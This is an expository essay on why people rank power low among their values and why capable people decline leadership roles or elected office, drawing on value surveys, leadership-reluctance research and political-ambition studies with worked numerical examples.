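People rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives. A rating of −1 means that it goes against their principles, 0 that it is not important, 3 that it is important, 6 that it is very important and 7 that it is of supreme importance. Since some people rate almost everything highly, researchers often subtract each person's average:

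priority = rating of a value − the person's average rating of all values

Suppose the nurse who turned down the post of head of nursing rates power 4, and her average rating is 5. A plumber who rarely gives high ratings rates power 3, and his average is 2. Subtracting each person's average gives power a priority of −1 for the nurse and +1 for the plumber, although the nurse rated it higher.

Schwartz prefers relative scores because most decisions involve giving up some of one value for another. But the nurse may really care more than the plumber about most things, including power. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, acknowledge research showing that a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of ticking high or low numbers. They still subtract that average because they want to compare values with each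 other.

### The common order

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for a common order of values in three sets of samples. The first came from 13 nations and was meant to be roughly representative, though some samples covered only one group, such as factory workers in Shanghai or employed white South Africans. The second included about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and the third about 19,000 college students in 54. Schwartz and Bardi shifted the ratings so that every sample averaged 4 overall, then gave each nation equal weight.

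| Value | 13 nations | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

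Power ranked last of the ten values in all three sets. Its average rating was still not far below 3, which means "important", so people on average gave power some weight in their lives.

Schwartz and Bardi measured how far nations agreed by correlating each nation's average ratings of the ten values with those of the other nations. The correlation was at least .80 in 83 percent of samples. Black African samples differed most from the common order. People in those samples rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low.

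Nations can agree on the overall order of values without all ranking power last. Among teachers, national averages for power had a standard deviation of 0.55, larger than for any other value except hedonism. A nation one standard deviation above the mean would rate power at 2.93, about the same as the international average for stimulation.

Two nations can also both rank power last but differ in how much they value it. American students rated power lowest among their values, but their rating of 2.67 was higher than the 2.39 given by students internationally.

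### Managers in 50 societies

Teachers and students may care less about authority than people with careers in business. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011), in *A Twenty-First Century Assessment of Values Across the Global Workforce*, surveyed 11,160 managers and professionals in 50 societies between 2000 and 2008. They standardized each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's ratings.

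Before this adjustment, Egyptian respondents rated power 5.00 and Austrians rated it 2.11. But the Egyptians also rated most other values highly, and after the adjustment their score for power was −0.22, compared with −1.06 for the Austrians. A negative score means that people rated power below their own average rating.

The mean score across the 50 societies is −0.66 for power, −0.54 for tradition and −0.41 for stimulation. Power therefore ranks last overall among people in business too, and it had the lowest or joint lowest score in just over half of the societies. The United Arab Emirates was the only society where people rated power above their own average. The difference was slight, and their answers to the four power items were too inconsistent to be a reliable measure.

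The sample included professionals who managed nobody, and the typical manager was fairly junior, so these results do not show what chief executives value.

### What the survey does not count as power

If power is the capacity to control outcomes that matter, Schwartz's power value covers only part of it. His self-direction value, whose items include freedom, independence and choosing one's own goals, is close to autonomy. People therefore rate one part of power, control over their own lives, near the top of their values and another part, control over others, at the bottom. This fits Lammers and colleagues' finding that autonomy, but not influence over others, satisfies the desire for power.

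Schwartz counts some of the desire for influence as achievement rather than power. One achievement item in the survey is "influential", defined as having an impact on people and events, which is very close to what psychologists look for when they score stories for the power motive. A columnist who wants to change how her country thinks about prisons, but has no wish to command anyone or get rich, could score high on achievement and low on power.

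The power value also combines things a person might want separately. A miser, for example, may want money but have no interest in giving orders. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues published a refined theory with 19 narrower values, which divides power into dominance (control over people) and control over resources. Researchers can combine the 19 values to recover the original ten. Witte and colleagues used the original ten because too few countries had representative data on the 19.

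### Whether people understate power

The survey uses the word "dominance" to explain social power, and few people like to admit that they want to dominate others, so respondents may understate how much they value power. Schwartz and Bardi cite research from 1997 in Finland and Israel to argue that the wish to look good does not distort the results. In that research, people who tended to present themselves favorably did not consistently give higher ratings to the values at the top of the common order.

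That research compared people with each other, so it could not detect an error that everyone makes. If everyone understated how much they value power by the same amount, the differences between people would stay the same, and those who wanted to look good would not stand out. Schwartz also points out that people's values predict how they vote, which jobs they choose and whether they cooperate, but a uniform error would not change these links either.

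The table of averages shows how large such an error would have to be. If people in the 13 nations understated power by one point and rated everything else honestly, its true average would be 3.35, which would move it from tenth place to eighth, above stimulation and tradition. Power would tie with achievement only if people understated it by 1.5 points, and with benevolence only if they understated it by almost 2.4. Embarrassment could easily explain why power comes last instead of eighth, but it is unlikely that most people put power first and are too embarrassed to say so.

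Ralston and colleagues promised their respondents anonymity, which should have reduced the pressure to look good. Anonymity would not have stopped people from deceiving themselves, however, and the stories people write about power are almost unrelated to the motives they report.

Schwartz also developed a less direct questionnaire, which describes people one at a time and asks how much each is like the respondent, without mentioning values. One portrait for power describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. When about 200 Israeli students completed both questionnaires, the averages for the ten values correlated at .95. The common order therefore does not depend on asking about abstract principles, though someone ashamed of wanting expensive things could hide it on either form.

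Power's rank could also depend on the items chosen to measure it. Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items into two halves 20 times and compared the rankings that the halves produced. In three-quarters of the splits, power moved by no more than one place. But every half drew on the same four power items, and an item about being able to get important things done might have scored much higher.

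### Whether averages hide a minority

If 90 people rate power 2 and 10 people rate it 6, the average is 2.4, almost exactly what Schwartz and Bardi found. Their result is therefore consistent with one person in ten regarding power as very important, which would be enough people to fill most senior posts.

Witte and colleagues object to averages for a similar reason. A country's average value profile may not resemble anyone who lives there. They instead counted how many people had each kind of profile, using answers from more than 92,000 people in 30 countries. The answers came from the 2012 and 2014 rounds of the European Social Survey, which uses a short version of Schwartz's portraits.

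The researchers first worked out an ideal profile for each value from its position in the circle. In the power profile, power comes first, achievement and security tie for second, and self-direction and universalism tie for last. They then correlated each person's answers with all ten profiles and assigned the person to the one with the highest correlation, if it was at least .50.

Almost nobody fitted the power profile. Russia had the highest share of any country, at 1.9 percent, and Germany's share was between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. By contrast, 32 percent of Finns fitted the universalism profile in 2014. About a third of all respondents fitted none of the ten profiles.

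These figures do not show how many people rate power highest. An ambitious lawyer might rank her values in this order: power, achievement, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation, security, benevolence, universalism, conformity, tradition. Her ranking correlates at only .35 with the power profile, because she cares about self-direction and not much about security. It correlates at .77 with the hedonism profile, so the method would count her as a hedonist even though she ranked power first and hedonism fourth.

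Witte and colleagues show that very few Europeans combine a love of power and security with little concern for independence or equality. Averages might hide a minority who rate power above all their other values, so researchers would need to report how many people do. Experiments suggest that this minority might be worth looking for, since about a third of the students in Pikulina and Tergiman's game paid for control over a stranger's earnings.

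### Guiding principles and useful tools

People may want power when they need it for something else, even if they don't consider it a guiding principle in life. The nurse may rate benevolence 7 and power 2, and still need authority over the rota to get more staff on the night shift. Her ratings would be honest, but they would not show whether she should take the job.

In the rule for seeking a position, a low rating for power is a clue about *D*, the direct taste for power. It is a poor guide to *B*, what the power would bring, because *B* depends on a person's other values and on whether power would serve them. Two people who both rate power 2 could differ greatly in *B* if one wants to reform the hospital and the other wants to spend more time painting.

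The rating also isn't a clean measure of *D*, because the survey does not ask people to ignore what power could do for them. Someone might rate wealth highly because she has four children to support. Researchers could learn about *B* by asking people how useful power would be for their main goals, and about *D* by then asking how much they would want power if they had already reached those goals.

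If people mostly want power as a means, that would also help explain its low rank, because they would give their high ratings to whatever they wanted it for.

### Why power might come last

Schwartz and Bardi propose instead that people's values reflect what groups need. The most important need is for close, cooperative relationships, since a group full of conflict may not survive. Groups also need members who work hard and solve problems, and they have to let members satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing.

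Benevolence serves the first need, so parents and teachers encourage it from an early age. Self-direction serves the second and third without usually harming anyone. The pursuit of power often involves exploiting others, so groups discourage it. They do not suppress it completely, because the prospect of power motivates people to work and because every society has some hierarchy to justify. This would explain why people give power some importance but less than their other values.

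The comparison with hedonism supports this account. Power and hedonism both mainly serve the individual, but hedonism ranks higher, and one person's pleasure need not come at another's expense. Tradition fits less well, because it ought to hold groups together but ranks only eighth or ninth. Schwartz and Bardi reply that tradition mostly concerns beliefs and symbols, which matter less in everyday dealings. That may be true, but if researchers can add such qualifications after seeing the results, their explanation could fit many different rankings. Schwartz and Bardi describe their account as tentative.

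If groups disapprove of power, their members may come to want it less, or they may learn to keep quiet about wanting it. Either would produce low ratings, which makes it harder to tell whether people rate power honestly.

Schwartz and Bardi also discuss an explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that close relationships and autonomy satisfy basic psychological needs directly, while money, fame and power do not. People would then care less about power even if nobody disapproved of it.

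The refined theory could help researchers choose between these accounts. If groups discourage whatever disrupts cooperation, dominance should rank below resources, because controlling people threatens cooperation more directly than owning things does. Self-determination theory gives no obvious reason to expect that difference.

Neither account deals much with danger, which Hobbes thought was the main reason people seek power. Ralston and colleagues found that people in business gave power more importance in societies that were less developed (a correlation of −.43 between power and development), less democratic (−.46) and less well governed (−.35). Their power items were less reliable in such societies, but the correlations were stronger, between −.56 and −.68, among the societies where the items worked well. A manager who cannot rely on the courts may have good reason to want powerful friends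 and money. She may also value power because she grew up in a society where people admire rank more openly, and a comparison between countries cannot separate the two explanations.

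## Why capable people decline to lead

Surveys of how many people want to lead give very different results, depending on whom researchers ask and which jobs they ask about. *Reluctance to lead* (Aycan, Özbilgin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 survey by CareerBuilder, a recruitment website, in which 66 percent of more than 3,500 American employees expressed no interest in a leadership role. *Don't judge a leader by their reluctance* (Moraligil, Aycan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 poll by Visier, a seller of workforce analysis software, in which 40 percent of employees hesitated to lead because of concerns about work-life balance. Both companies may benefit from reports that leaders are in short supply.

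*Gender disparities in Australia’s specialist digital health workforce*, a 2025 study, found that 31 percent of the 599 people who answered wanted to reach a senior leadership position, including 47 percent of men and 24 percent of women. In *Differences in leadership ambition of women and men*, a 2026 survey of Dutch heart researchers, 61 percent of the 143 doctoral candidates aimed to lead and 18 percent did not. The Dutch question covered a wider range of jobs, from leading a research group to running a company.

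These surveys measure ambition and do not count people who turned down an offer. Someone who says she wants to lead may refuse when she sees the hours, while someone who never thought of leading may accept because a boss she likes asks her. Others may say they are not interested because they don't expect anyone to choose them. Company records could also miss many refusals, since a manager may not offer a post to someone who has hinted she would decline.

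### Wanting to lead and still refusing

In 2001 the psychologists Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow introduced the idea of *motivation to lead*, meaning lasting differences in how readily people take on leadership training and roles, how hard they work at leading and how long they keep at it. They divided it into three parts: liking to lead, feeling a duty to lead, and being willing to lead without weighing the drawbacks.

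Aycan and Shelia (2019), in *Leadership? no, thanks!*, argued that researchers should also measure *worries about leadership*, meaning worries about the harm a leadership role might bring. Across four studies, including a laboratory experiment and a field study, they found three kinds: worries about failure, work-life imbalance and harm. People who worried more tended to be more neurotic and more concerned with avoiding losses and mistakes. Their scores did not reliably match bodily signs of emotion, so the measure rests mainly on self-reports.

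Worries about leadership turned out to be unrelated to motivation to lead. Suppose half of a hospital's nurses have above-average motivation and half have above-average worries. If the two are unrelated, the share with both is about

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or a quarter of the nurses. If worrying were just another name for not wanting to lead, hardly anyone would be in that group.

A nurse in this group can want to lead and still refuse. In the rule for seeking a position, liking to lead raises *D*, the direct taste for power, while worries raise *C*, the cost. If she enjoys being in charge but her worries bring the cost to 10, the sum is 8 + 1 − 10 = −1, and she declines. A talk on the pleasures of leadership would not change her mind, but a deputy to take the evening calls might. Consistent with this, Aycan and Shelia found that worries helped predict who emerged as a leader even when they took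 motivation into account.

It is a little surprising that measures of worry about leading and motivation to lead are unrelated, because people who worry about the downsides of leading presumably take them into account. A total motivation score may hide a link between worries and the part of motivation that involves weighing those downsides. Sherman and colleagues found lower stress levels among leaders, which suggests that people's worries can also be wrong.

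*Reluctance to lead* is hesitation to take up or exercise an available leadership role. In her 2018 dissertation, *Hesitant at the Helm*, Danielle Tussing described it as something that even people motivated to lead can feel. Aycan and colleagues apply the term only to people with high potential, and extend it to those who already lead but doubt that they suit the role. They regard reluctance as a mix of interest in leading and concern about it, so someone with no interest in leading is not reluctant in this sense.

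Motivation and worries tend to be fairly stable, but Aycan and colleagues expect reluctance to change with a person's circumstances. An employee might hesitate because her company is going through a major reorganisation, the job involves too much travel for the pay, or she has a relative to look after. A manager who took the job eagerly might become reluctant when a crisis makes it harder.

Aycan and colleagues think the right support could turn reluctance into confidence, because reluctant people have not firmly decided against leading. They argue for this but do not test it, and some of their own examples count against it. An employee with a sick relative, for instance, may already have plenty of confidence but too little time to lead.

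### Fear of looking bossy

People may also hold back because leading could harm their reputation. In *Do I Dare?*, Lee Cunningham, Sonday and Ashford asked people about this and identified three common fears: seeming bossy, seeming unqualified and seeming different from one's peers. People can fear seeming different even when the attention is favourable. One participant, quoted in SC Women in Leadership's *Are You Afraid to Identify as a Leader?*, was comfortable leading but wanted "to be on the same level as everyone else".

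The research included more than 1,700 people, among them employees, business students and US Air Force cadets. Those who worried more about their image were less likely to think of themselves as leaders, and others were then less likely to see them as leaders. The strength of the first link depended on whether people thought leadership ability was fixed or could be developed. A person who believes it is fixed might see one badly run meeting as proof that she will never lead well.

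In a podcast excerpted in Needham's *Three fears that make people reluctant to act as leaders* (2022), Lee Cunningham said that only about 16 percent of the business students her team surveyed identified as leaders. Most said it depended on the situation. Women were less likely than men to identify as leaders, although both feared seeming domineering.

To test whether the fears cause people to hold back, the researchers had some participants listen to a podcast that presented leadership as risky and others to one that presented it as low-risk. Those who heard the first were less likely to see themselves as leaders or act as leaders. The difference between the groups doesn't show whether the first podcast discouraged people or the second encouraged them, and a change in mood may not last until the next promotion round.

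Lee Cunningham also said on the podcast that most people will not admit to these fears in public and find it easier to say they are "just not the leader type". If she is right, some people who appear to dislike power are actually afraid of embarrassment. A nurse who tells her manager that she hates giving orders may be describing *D* when her real reason is *C*. A researcher who asks people why they declined a job could therefore record the wrong reason.

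*The Risky Side of Leadership* (Zhang, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2020) found that people feared leading would damage their relationships with colleagues, make them look bad or get them blamed if the group failed. *Why Capable People Are Reluctant to Lead* (2021), the researchers' summary for managers, quotes someone who expected that "the potential bad results could be pinned onto me".

Researchers followed 454 students in 89 consulting teams on a business degree, asking at several points how risky leading seemed and how much each member was leading. Students whose sense of risk fell over time contributed more leadership overall, though the pattern differed between the three risks studied, which included harm to relationships and to image. Worries about these two fell more slowly in teams with more clashes of personality or values. Disagreements about the work itself were less discouraging.

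These students may have started to lead because they saw less risk in it, or they may have seen less risk because they had started to lead and found that nobody minded. They were also leading informally, by guiding a discussion or dividing up tasks, and could stop whenever they liked, unlike a head of nursing, who has to keep supervising her friends even if she finds that they resent her.

People can lead without becoming less popular. In the groups that Cheng and colleagues studied, admired members were both influential and well liked. A person who fears looking bossy may be thinking only of leaders who intimidate others.

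Some people are happy to lead but object to being called leaders. Aycan and colleagues describe research by Goodwin on people in the arts who did the work of leading but rejected the title. *When Qualified Women Resist the Leader Label*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of 324 professionals in which those who were less comfortable with the label were less likely to see themselves as leaders and to pursue opportunities to lead. An employer might get more applicants for the same job by calling it "coordinator", though probably not from people who dislike its duties, such as evening calls.

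### Deciding for other people

Managers can use their power to do what they want, but they also have to answer for what happens to their staff. In 2012 Kai Sassenberg, Naomi Ellemers and Daan Scheepers found that people were more attracted to power when they thought of it as an opportunity to pursue their goals than when they thought of it as a responsibility for others. A hospital may therefore get more applicants for head of nursing if it advertises the job as a chance to reshape the wards than if it stresses the safety of 600 patients.

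Edelson, Polania and colleagues (2018), in *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions*, measured how far responsibility puts people off making decisions. Volunteers in small groups chose between a safe option and a gamble. According to a report by the American radio network NPR, which the broadcaster KQED republished, each player could decide alone or leave the choice to a majority vote. In some rounds the result affected only the player's own winnings, and in others it affected everyone's. The researchers defined *responsibility aversion* as a lower willingness to decide when other people's winnings were at stake:

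responsibility aversion = share of group choices handed over − share of own choices handed over

Suppose one player hands over 30 percent of the choices that affect only herself and 45 percent of those that affect the group. Her responsibility aversion is the difference, 15 percentage points. A second player hands over 70 percent of both kinds, so his responsibility aversion is zero, although he makes far fewer decisions himself. A manager who consults her staff about everything can therefore have as little responsibility aversion as one who never consults anyone.

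The large majority of players were averse to responsibility because they wanted to be more certain of the best choice when it affected others. Someone who would choose for herself when she was 60 percent sure, for example, might want to be 70 percent sure before choosing for the group. Players' attitudes to risk and losses did not explain this aversion, and neither did how much they valued making decisions.

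The researchers then compared players' responsibility aversion with their scores on leadership questionnaires and their experience of leading outside the laboratory, including the ranks they had reached in the Scouts or in the Swiss army, where service is compulsory for men. Players with less responsibility aversion had higher leadership scores. According to a longer summary of the research reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Follow the Leader*, the results also predicted leadership scores in a new sample of people.

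The neuroscientist Tali Sharot, who was not involved in the study, told NPR that it was unclear whether a steady approach to deciding for others had made people leaders or had developed through leading. Army officers, for example, get plenty of practice at such decisions. ZNZ News reports that people with little responsibility aversion won no more money for their groups than others did, so they were no better at the task.

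Edelson and colleagues did not ask players how confident they were. A person makes a decision herself if

her confidence in her own judgement > the certainty she requires

so responsibility could make her hold back by raising the certainty she requires or by lowering her confidence. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, tested the second possibility with a task that involved no gambling. Participants saw two circles for 0.7 seconds, said which contained more dots and rated how confident they were. A correct answer sometimes earned money only for them and sometimes also for three people they had just met.

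Participants were just as accurate when deciding for the group as when deciding for themselves, but slightly less confident. The gap persisted among 108 other people who received regular feedback showing that they did equally well in both cases. Quadrupling the reward when only the participant stood to gain had no effect on confidence, so the larger sum at stake in group decisions does not explain the gap.

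In another task, participants could hand the decision to a panel of experts who were right either 70 or 90 percent of the time. They used the better panel more often when the group's money was at stake, and their loss of confidence was enough to explain the increase. Responsibility did not change how often they used the weaker panel. Participants generally preferred to keep control, whether or not they were deciding for others, and earned less as a result. Their doubts when deciding for the group may therefore have brought them closer to the best choice.

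People who felt closer to their group lost more confidence when deciding for it. The correlations ranged from −.15 to −.30 across the three versions of the task, and the weakest could be due to chance. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, the nurses who care most about their colleagues may feel least sure of themselves when deciding for them. This would fit Cassar and colleagues' finding that generous people were less willing to run for election.

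Some of the lost confidence may have come from fear of embarrassment, because participants knew that the researchers would tell the other members how much they had earned for the group. Bao and colleagues suggest both guilt and fear of blame as explanations. Turning down a promotion is also much harder than handing over a choice about dots, because the person gives up money and may lose her manager's goodwill.

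### Who holds back

In 2012, Cameron Anderson and colleagues studied why some people prefer a low position in a group. Nearly everyone may want respect, but when the researchers looked at rank separately, they found that many people preferred a middling or low one. People who thought they had little to contribute were more likely to prefer a lower rank, mainly because they believed others expected them to stay there.

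Deferring to others makes sense if people judge their own value correctly, because a group gains little from having its weakest members compete to run it. But a capable person who underestimates herself will step aside for someone less capable. She may also misjudge what others expect of her, especially if nobody has told her they would like her to lead.

Other people have no doubts about their ability but dislike what they think they would have to do to rise. Peter Belmi and Kristin Laurin reported in 2016 that people from lower social classes were less inclined to seek power, partly because they were less willing to play politics, such as by flattering the right people or using friendships to get ahead. Playing politics may in fact help, since Anderson and colleagues' research on careers linked it to having more power. An employer that promotes people on their record, and can convince staff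 that it does, might get more applicants from poorer backgrounds.

Francesca Gino and two colleagues reported in 2015 that women thought they could reach high positions as easily as men could, but wanted those positions less. Women listed more life goals than men, and a smaller share of those goals concerned power at work. They also expected a promotion to bring more sacrifices and conflict. Under the rule for seeking a position, the women estimated the same *p* as men but a higher *C*.

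Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct, but her results on promotion need support from independent researchers. Women were also less interested in senior posts in the Australian survey of health workers, but in the Dutch survey the difference between men and women could have been due to chance. *Do Predictors of Career Success Differ between Swedish Women and Men?* compared more than 6,000 employees and found that about as many women as men were very eager to advance, but more women were not at all eager. An average difference between men and women may therefore come mostly from the people least eager to advance.

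The evidence that family life explains such differences is weaker. In the Australian survey, just under 25 percent of both women and men named work-life balance as what mattered most in a new job. Wanting children made no difference to leadership ambition among the Dutch researchers. In *Sex-specific determinants of leadership aspirations among general internal medicine physicians in Switzerland*, a 2026 study, women's career ambitions were not associated with having or wanting children, adequate childcare, or how they divided housework with a partner.

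In a study of Swiss women doctors, those who were dissatisfied with their work were less likely to have higher career ambitions. Women with such ambitions had about twice the odds of feeling discriminated against at work. Discrimination is unlikely to have made them ambitious, so women who try to rise may meet more of it or notice it more. The study included only women still working as doctors, so it would have missed any who had left because they could not combine the job with a family.

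Women may also hold back from leading because they expect resistance. Aycan and colleagues cite research by Li in which women who expected followers to resist a female leader were more reluctant to lead, even where there was no evidence of systematic resistance. Their expectation could come from experience in an earlier job. It could also persist because a woman who doesn't take the post can't find out how her staff would have treated her.

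### Whether reluctant leaders do better

Tussing predicted that leaders' effectiveness would rise with reluctance at first and then fall. The idea that a little reluctance might help was based on Keltner and colleagues' theory that power makes people bolder and less inhibited. A leader with some doubts might keep that boldness in check and let her staff make more of the decisions, but one with many doubts might put off every decision until it was too late.

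A simple equation can produce this shape. Suppose reluctance *R* runs from 0 to 5 and a leader's effectiveness out of 100 is

effectiveness = 50 + 4R − 2R²

In this invented example, slight reluctance increases a leader's effectiveness a little and strong reluctance reduces it a lot. A leader with no reluctance (*R* = 0) scores 50 for effectiveness. The score peaks at 52 when *R* is 1, returns to 50 when *R* is 2, and drops to 20 when *R* is 5.

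Tussing's study of leaders in hospital nursing units broadly supported her prediction, but effectiveness increased with reluctance only up to a low level of reluctance. Slightly reluctant leaders did better partly because they gave their staff more power. Her results do not support the popular idea that the best leaders are those who least want the job.

In a separate experiment, Tussing found that even slight reluctance made people less likely to emerge as leaders, because others expect a leader to be eager. She calls this a paradox because the people best suited to lead are less likely to get the chance. The nurse in the earlier examples might admit doubts in an interview and lose the job to a colleague who has none but would run the wards slightly worse.

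This bias could also distort the comparison between nursing leaders. If hospitals mark candidates down for seeming reluctant, a hesitant nurse has to be better than her confident rivals in other ways to be promoted. Suppose a hospital promotes anyone who scores at least 70 for skill but takes off 10 points for visible doubts. Every hesitant leader it appoints will have a skill score of at least 80, while some confident ones will have only 70. The hesitant leaders would then do better on average even if their doubts didn't help them lead.

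Moraligil and colleagues have published plans for three studies of these questions. They intend to develop a scale for reluctance, test whether personnel staff pass over reluctant candidates who are as able as the others, and compare leaders' reluctance with how effective their employees find them. However, the third study, like Tussing's, will include only people who became leaders.

Moraligil and colleagues mention Moses and George Washington as examples of successful reluctant leaders. Moses told God that he spoke too poorly to lead the Israelites, and Washington left home for the presidency with "a mind oppressed with more anxious and painful sensations". Both are famous because they accepted and succeeded. Washington's doubts may have been partly a matter of manners, since a politician of his time could lose respect by appearing to want office.

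Choosing leaders at random would give a fairer test. A hospital could ask qualified nurses who were willing to head a ward for six months how reluctant they felt, then draw lots among them. Nurses would not have to hide their doubts to be promoted, and the hospital could see whether hesitant nurses ran their wards better than equally skilled confident ones. The test would not cover nurses who were too reluctant to enter the draw.

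## Why most citizens never seek elected office

Nobody offers most citizens a seat in parliament, as an employer might offer a nurse a promotion. Anyone who wants one has to come forward, ask strangers for their votes and risk losing in public. *All Ambition is Local* (Hayes and Lawless, 2025) reports that only 2.1 percent of people across five American surveys from 2017 and 2024 had ever run for any elected office.

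Many more people have considered running for office than have run. *Nascent political ambition* means having ever considered running, whether or not one does. Fox and Lawless (2005), in *To run or not to run for office*, developed the concept to study people's first interest in politics, long before they choose a particular seat.

### How many people consider it

In July 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 494 American adults about running for office in the future. Seventy percent said they were unlikely to ever run, 14 percent had no current interest but did not rule it out, 13 percent might run if the opportunity arose, and only 3 percent definitely wanted to (*Seven in ten say they're unlikely to ever run for office*).

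Surveys give higher figures when they ask whether people have thought about running in the past. In Change Research's *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition Persists in 2026* (2026), 28 percent of 2,006 registered voters said they had thought about running. That figure includes anyone who ​once considered it, however briefly, even if they are now certain they never will run. Registered voters are also likely to be more interested in politics than other adults.

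Apolitical Foundation's *One in Four Aspire to Public Office* describes a 2024 survey of 28,191 people in 29 countries. Slightly more than one in four had run for office, planned to or were considering it, and the share reached 41 percent in Africa and the Middle East. The survey was online, so in countries where many people lack internet access, respondents may be more ambitious than the general population.

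The table compares Hayes and Lawless's five surveys with their survey of 5,076 "potential candidates", Americans whose backgrounds resemble those of people who run for office. Most were graduates with full-time jobs, and about half were lawyers, business leaders, educators or political activists.

| Closest they had come to running | General public | Potential candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought about it | 83% | about 60% |
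| It had crossed their mind | about 12% | about 27% |
| Seriously considered it | 2.9% | 7% |
| Had run | 2.1% | 6% |

The share of people who run is the share who consider it multiplied by the share of those who go ahead. For the general public, this is

0.17 × 0.12 ≈ 0.02

Five in six Americans never consider running for office, and about seven in eight of those who do consider it have not run. Potential candidates were more than twice as likely as Americans overall to consider running, but among people who had considered it, they were only slightly more likely to have run (15 percent compared with 12 percent).

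There are too few seats for everyone. The United States has more than 500,000 elected posts, or about one for every 500 adults, and there are only 44,000 national parliamentarians worldwide. But many local posts attract too few candidates. In a 2025 survey by CLOSUP, a University of Michigan research centre, leaders of 77 percent of Michigan's local governments said that not enough residents were willing to run (*Many Michigan local governments struggle to find residents willing to run*).

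### A town council and a national parliament

Cassar and colleagues, like Black, treat running for office as a decision about costs and benefits. They add up the money a leader earns, the status or pleasure of competing, and the satisfaction of helping others, then subtract the costs of entering the race. Most of this fits the rule p × B + D − C, but the pleasure of competing does not, because a candidate can enjoy a campaign and still lose.

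Suppose a teacher is considering running for her town council or the national parliament. She has a 50% chance of winning the council seat and a 2% chance of winning the parliamentary seat, which would let her achieve ten times as much. She mildly enjoys being in charge, which is worth 2 points to her. She gets that enjoyment, and bears the burdens of serving, only if she wins.

| | Town council | National parliament |
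|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, *p* | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| What the seat would bring, *B* | 10 | 100 |
| *p* × *B* | 5 | 2 |
| Taste for power, *D* | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 |
| Campaign plus serving, *C* | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 15 + 0.02 × 30 = 15.6 |
| Sum | +1 | −13.56 |

A citizen might run for the local council but not for parliament, because she would need a better than one-in-five chance of winning to make the national seat worth trying for. This pattern fits one of Hayes and Lawless's national surveys, in which 47 percent of Americans were open to running for at least one local office, but only 12 percent were open to running for a state or federal one.

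Wanting power much more would hardly affect her decision about parliament. If being in charge were worth 50 points to her, the sum for the national seat would still be about −12.6, because she would probably lose. The sum for the council would rise from 1 to 25. People who run for seats they are very unlikely to win must therefore overestimate their chances or want something from the campaign itself, like the lawyers in Black's research who ran for the publicity.

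*B* also depends on who else is running. If a neighbour who shares the teacher's views is already a strong candidate for the council, the teacher will get most of what she wants without running herself.

If nobody else wants the council seat, her chance of winning is close to 1 and the sum rises to 5. A poor chance of winning therefore cannot explain why so many Michigan governments lack candidates. Residents may see little to gain from serving on the council, or find the work too demanding. They may also never have considered running.

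### Who thinks of themselves as a candidate

Fox and Lawless have studied people who are well placed to run since 2001, in what they call the Citizen Political Ambition Study. They chose lawyers, business leaders, educators and people working in politics, because these were the commonest backgrounds among American officeholders. In 2021 they added a broader sample that also included graduates in other full-time jobs. Fox and Lawless, in *The Invincible Gender Gap in Political Ambition*, report how many had ever considered running:

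| Sample | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four professions, 2001 | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Four professions, 2011 | 62% | 46% | 16 |
| Four professions, 2021 | 57% | 40% | 17 |
| Broader sample, 2021 | 47% | 32% | 15 |

The number of women in Congress doubled over the same period. This can happen without more women considering a run for office, because Congress has only 535 members and parties can recruit from the women who are already interested.

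Change Research also found a 16-point gap in 2026, when 36 percent of men and 20 percent of women said they had thought about running. This gap is proportionally larger than the one in 2001, because fewer people in the general electorate consider running. Women voters in 2026 were only 56 percent as likely as men to have considered it, compared with about 73 percent for women in the four professions in 2001.

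Fox and Lawless emphasise how qualified people feel as one of two reasons for the gap between men and women. In the broader 2021 sample, 30 percent of men and 16 percent of women rated themselves "very qualified" to run, although their careers and political experience were similar. With other differences accounted for, a white woman who felt unqualified had a 14 percent chance of having considered running, compared with 36 percent if she felt very qualified. For white men the figures were 19 and 46 percent.

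Among people equally confident in their qualifications, men were still more likely than women to have considered running for office. Lawless and Fox's *It Takes More than a Candidate*, an earlier draft of the article, reports that the gap fell from 16 points to 9 after accounting for self-rated qualifications. Some people may also feel qualified because they have considered running and looked into what it takes.

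The other reason is encouragement. Men were more likely to have had a party leader, elected official or activist suggest that they run. A white woman who had received such a suggestion had a 56 percent chance of having considered running, compared with 23 percent for one who had not. But politicians probably approach people who already seem interested, so the suggestion may not explain the whole difference.

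In the 2001 survey, people who grew up in families that talked about politics were also more inclined to run. Fox and Lawless argue that Americans still grow up seeing politics as a job for men, which would help explain women's lower self-ratings and lack of encouragement. Most women in the 2021 sample thought female candidates face more scrutiny than men.

Women who run for Congress win about as often as men. If only unusually strong women run, however, this could mean that voters or parties demand more of women than of men, so equal win rates alone do not show that women who doubt their chances are mistaken.

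### Aversion to elections

Someone who says she isn't qualified may doubt that she could do the job, or only that she could get elected. Kanthak and Woon (2015) separated these doubts in an experiment, reported in *Election aversion means that leveling the electoral playing field may not be enough*. They put 350 American students into groups of five and paid them to add up two-digit numbers. Each student's pay then depended mainly on how many sums one representative of the group solved, so everyone gained if the best adder was the representative.

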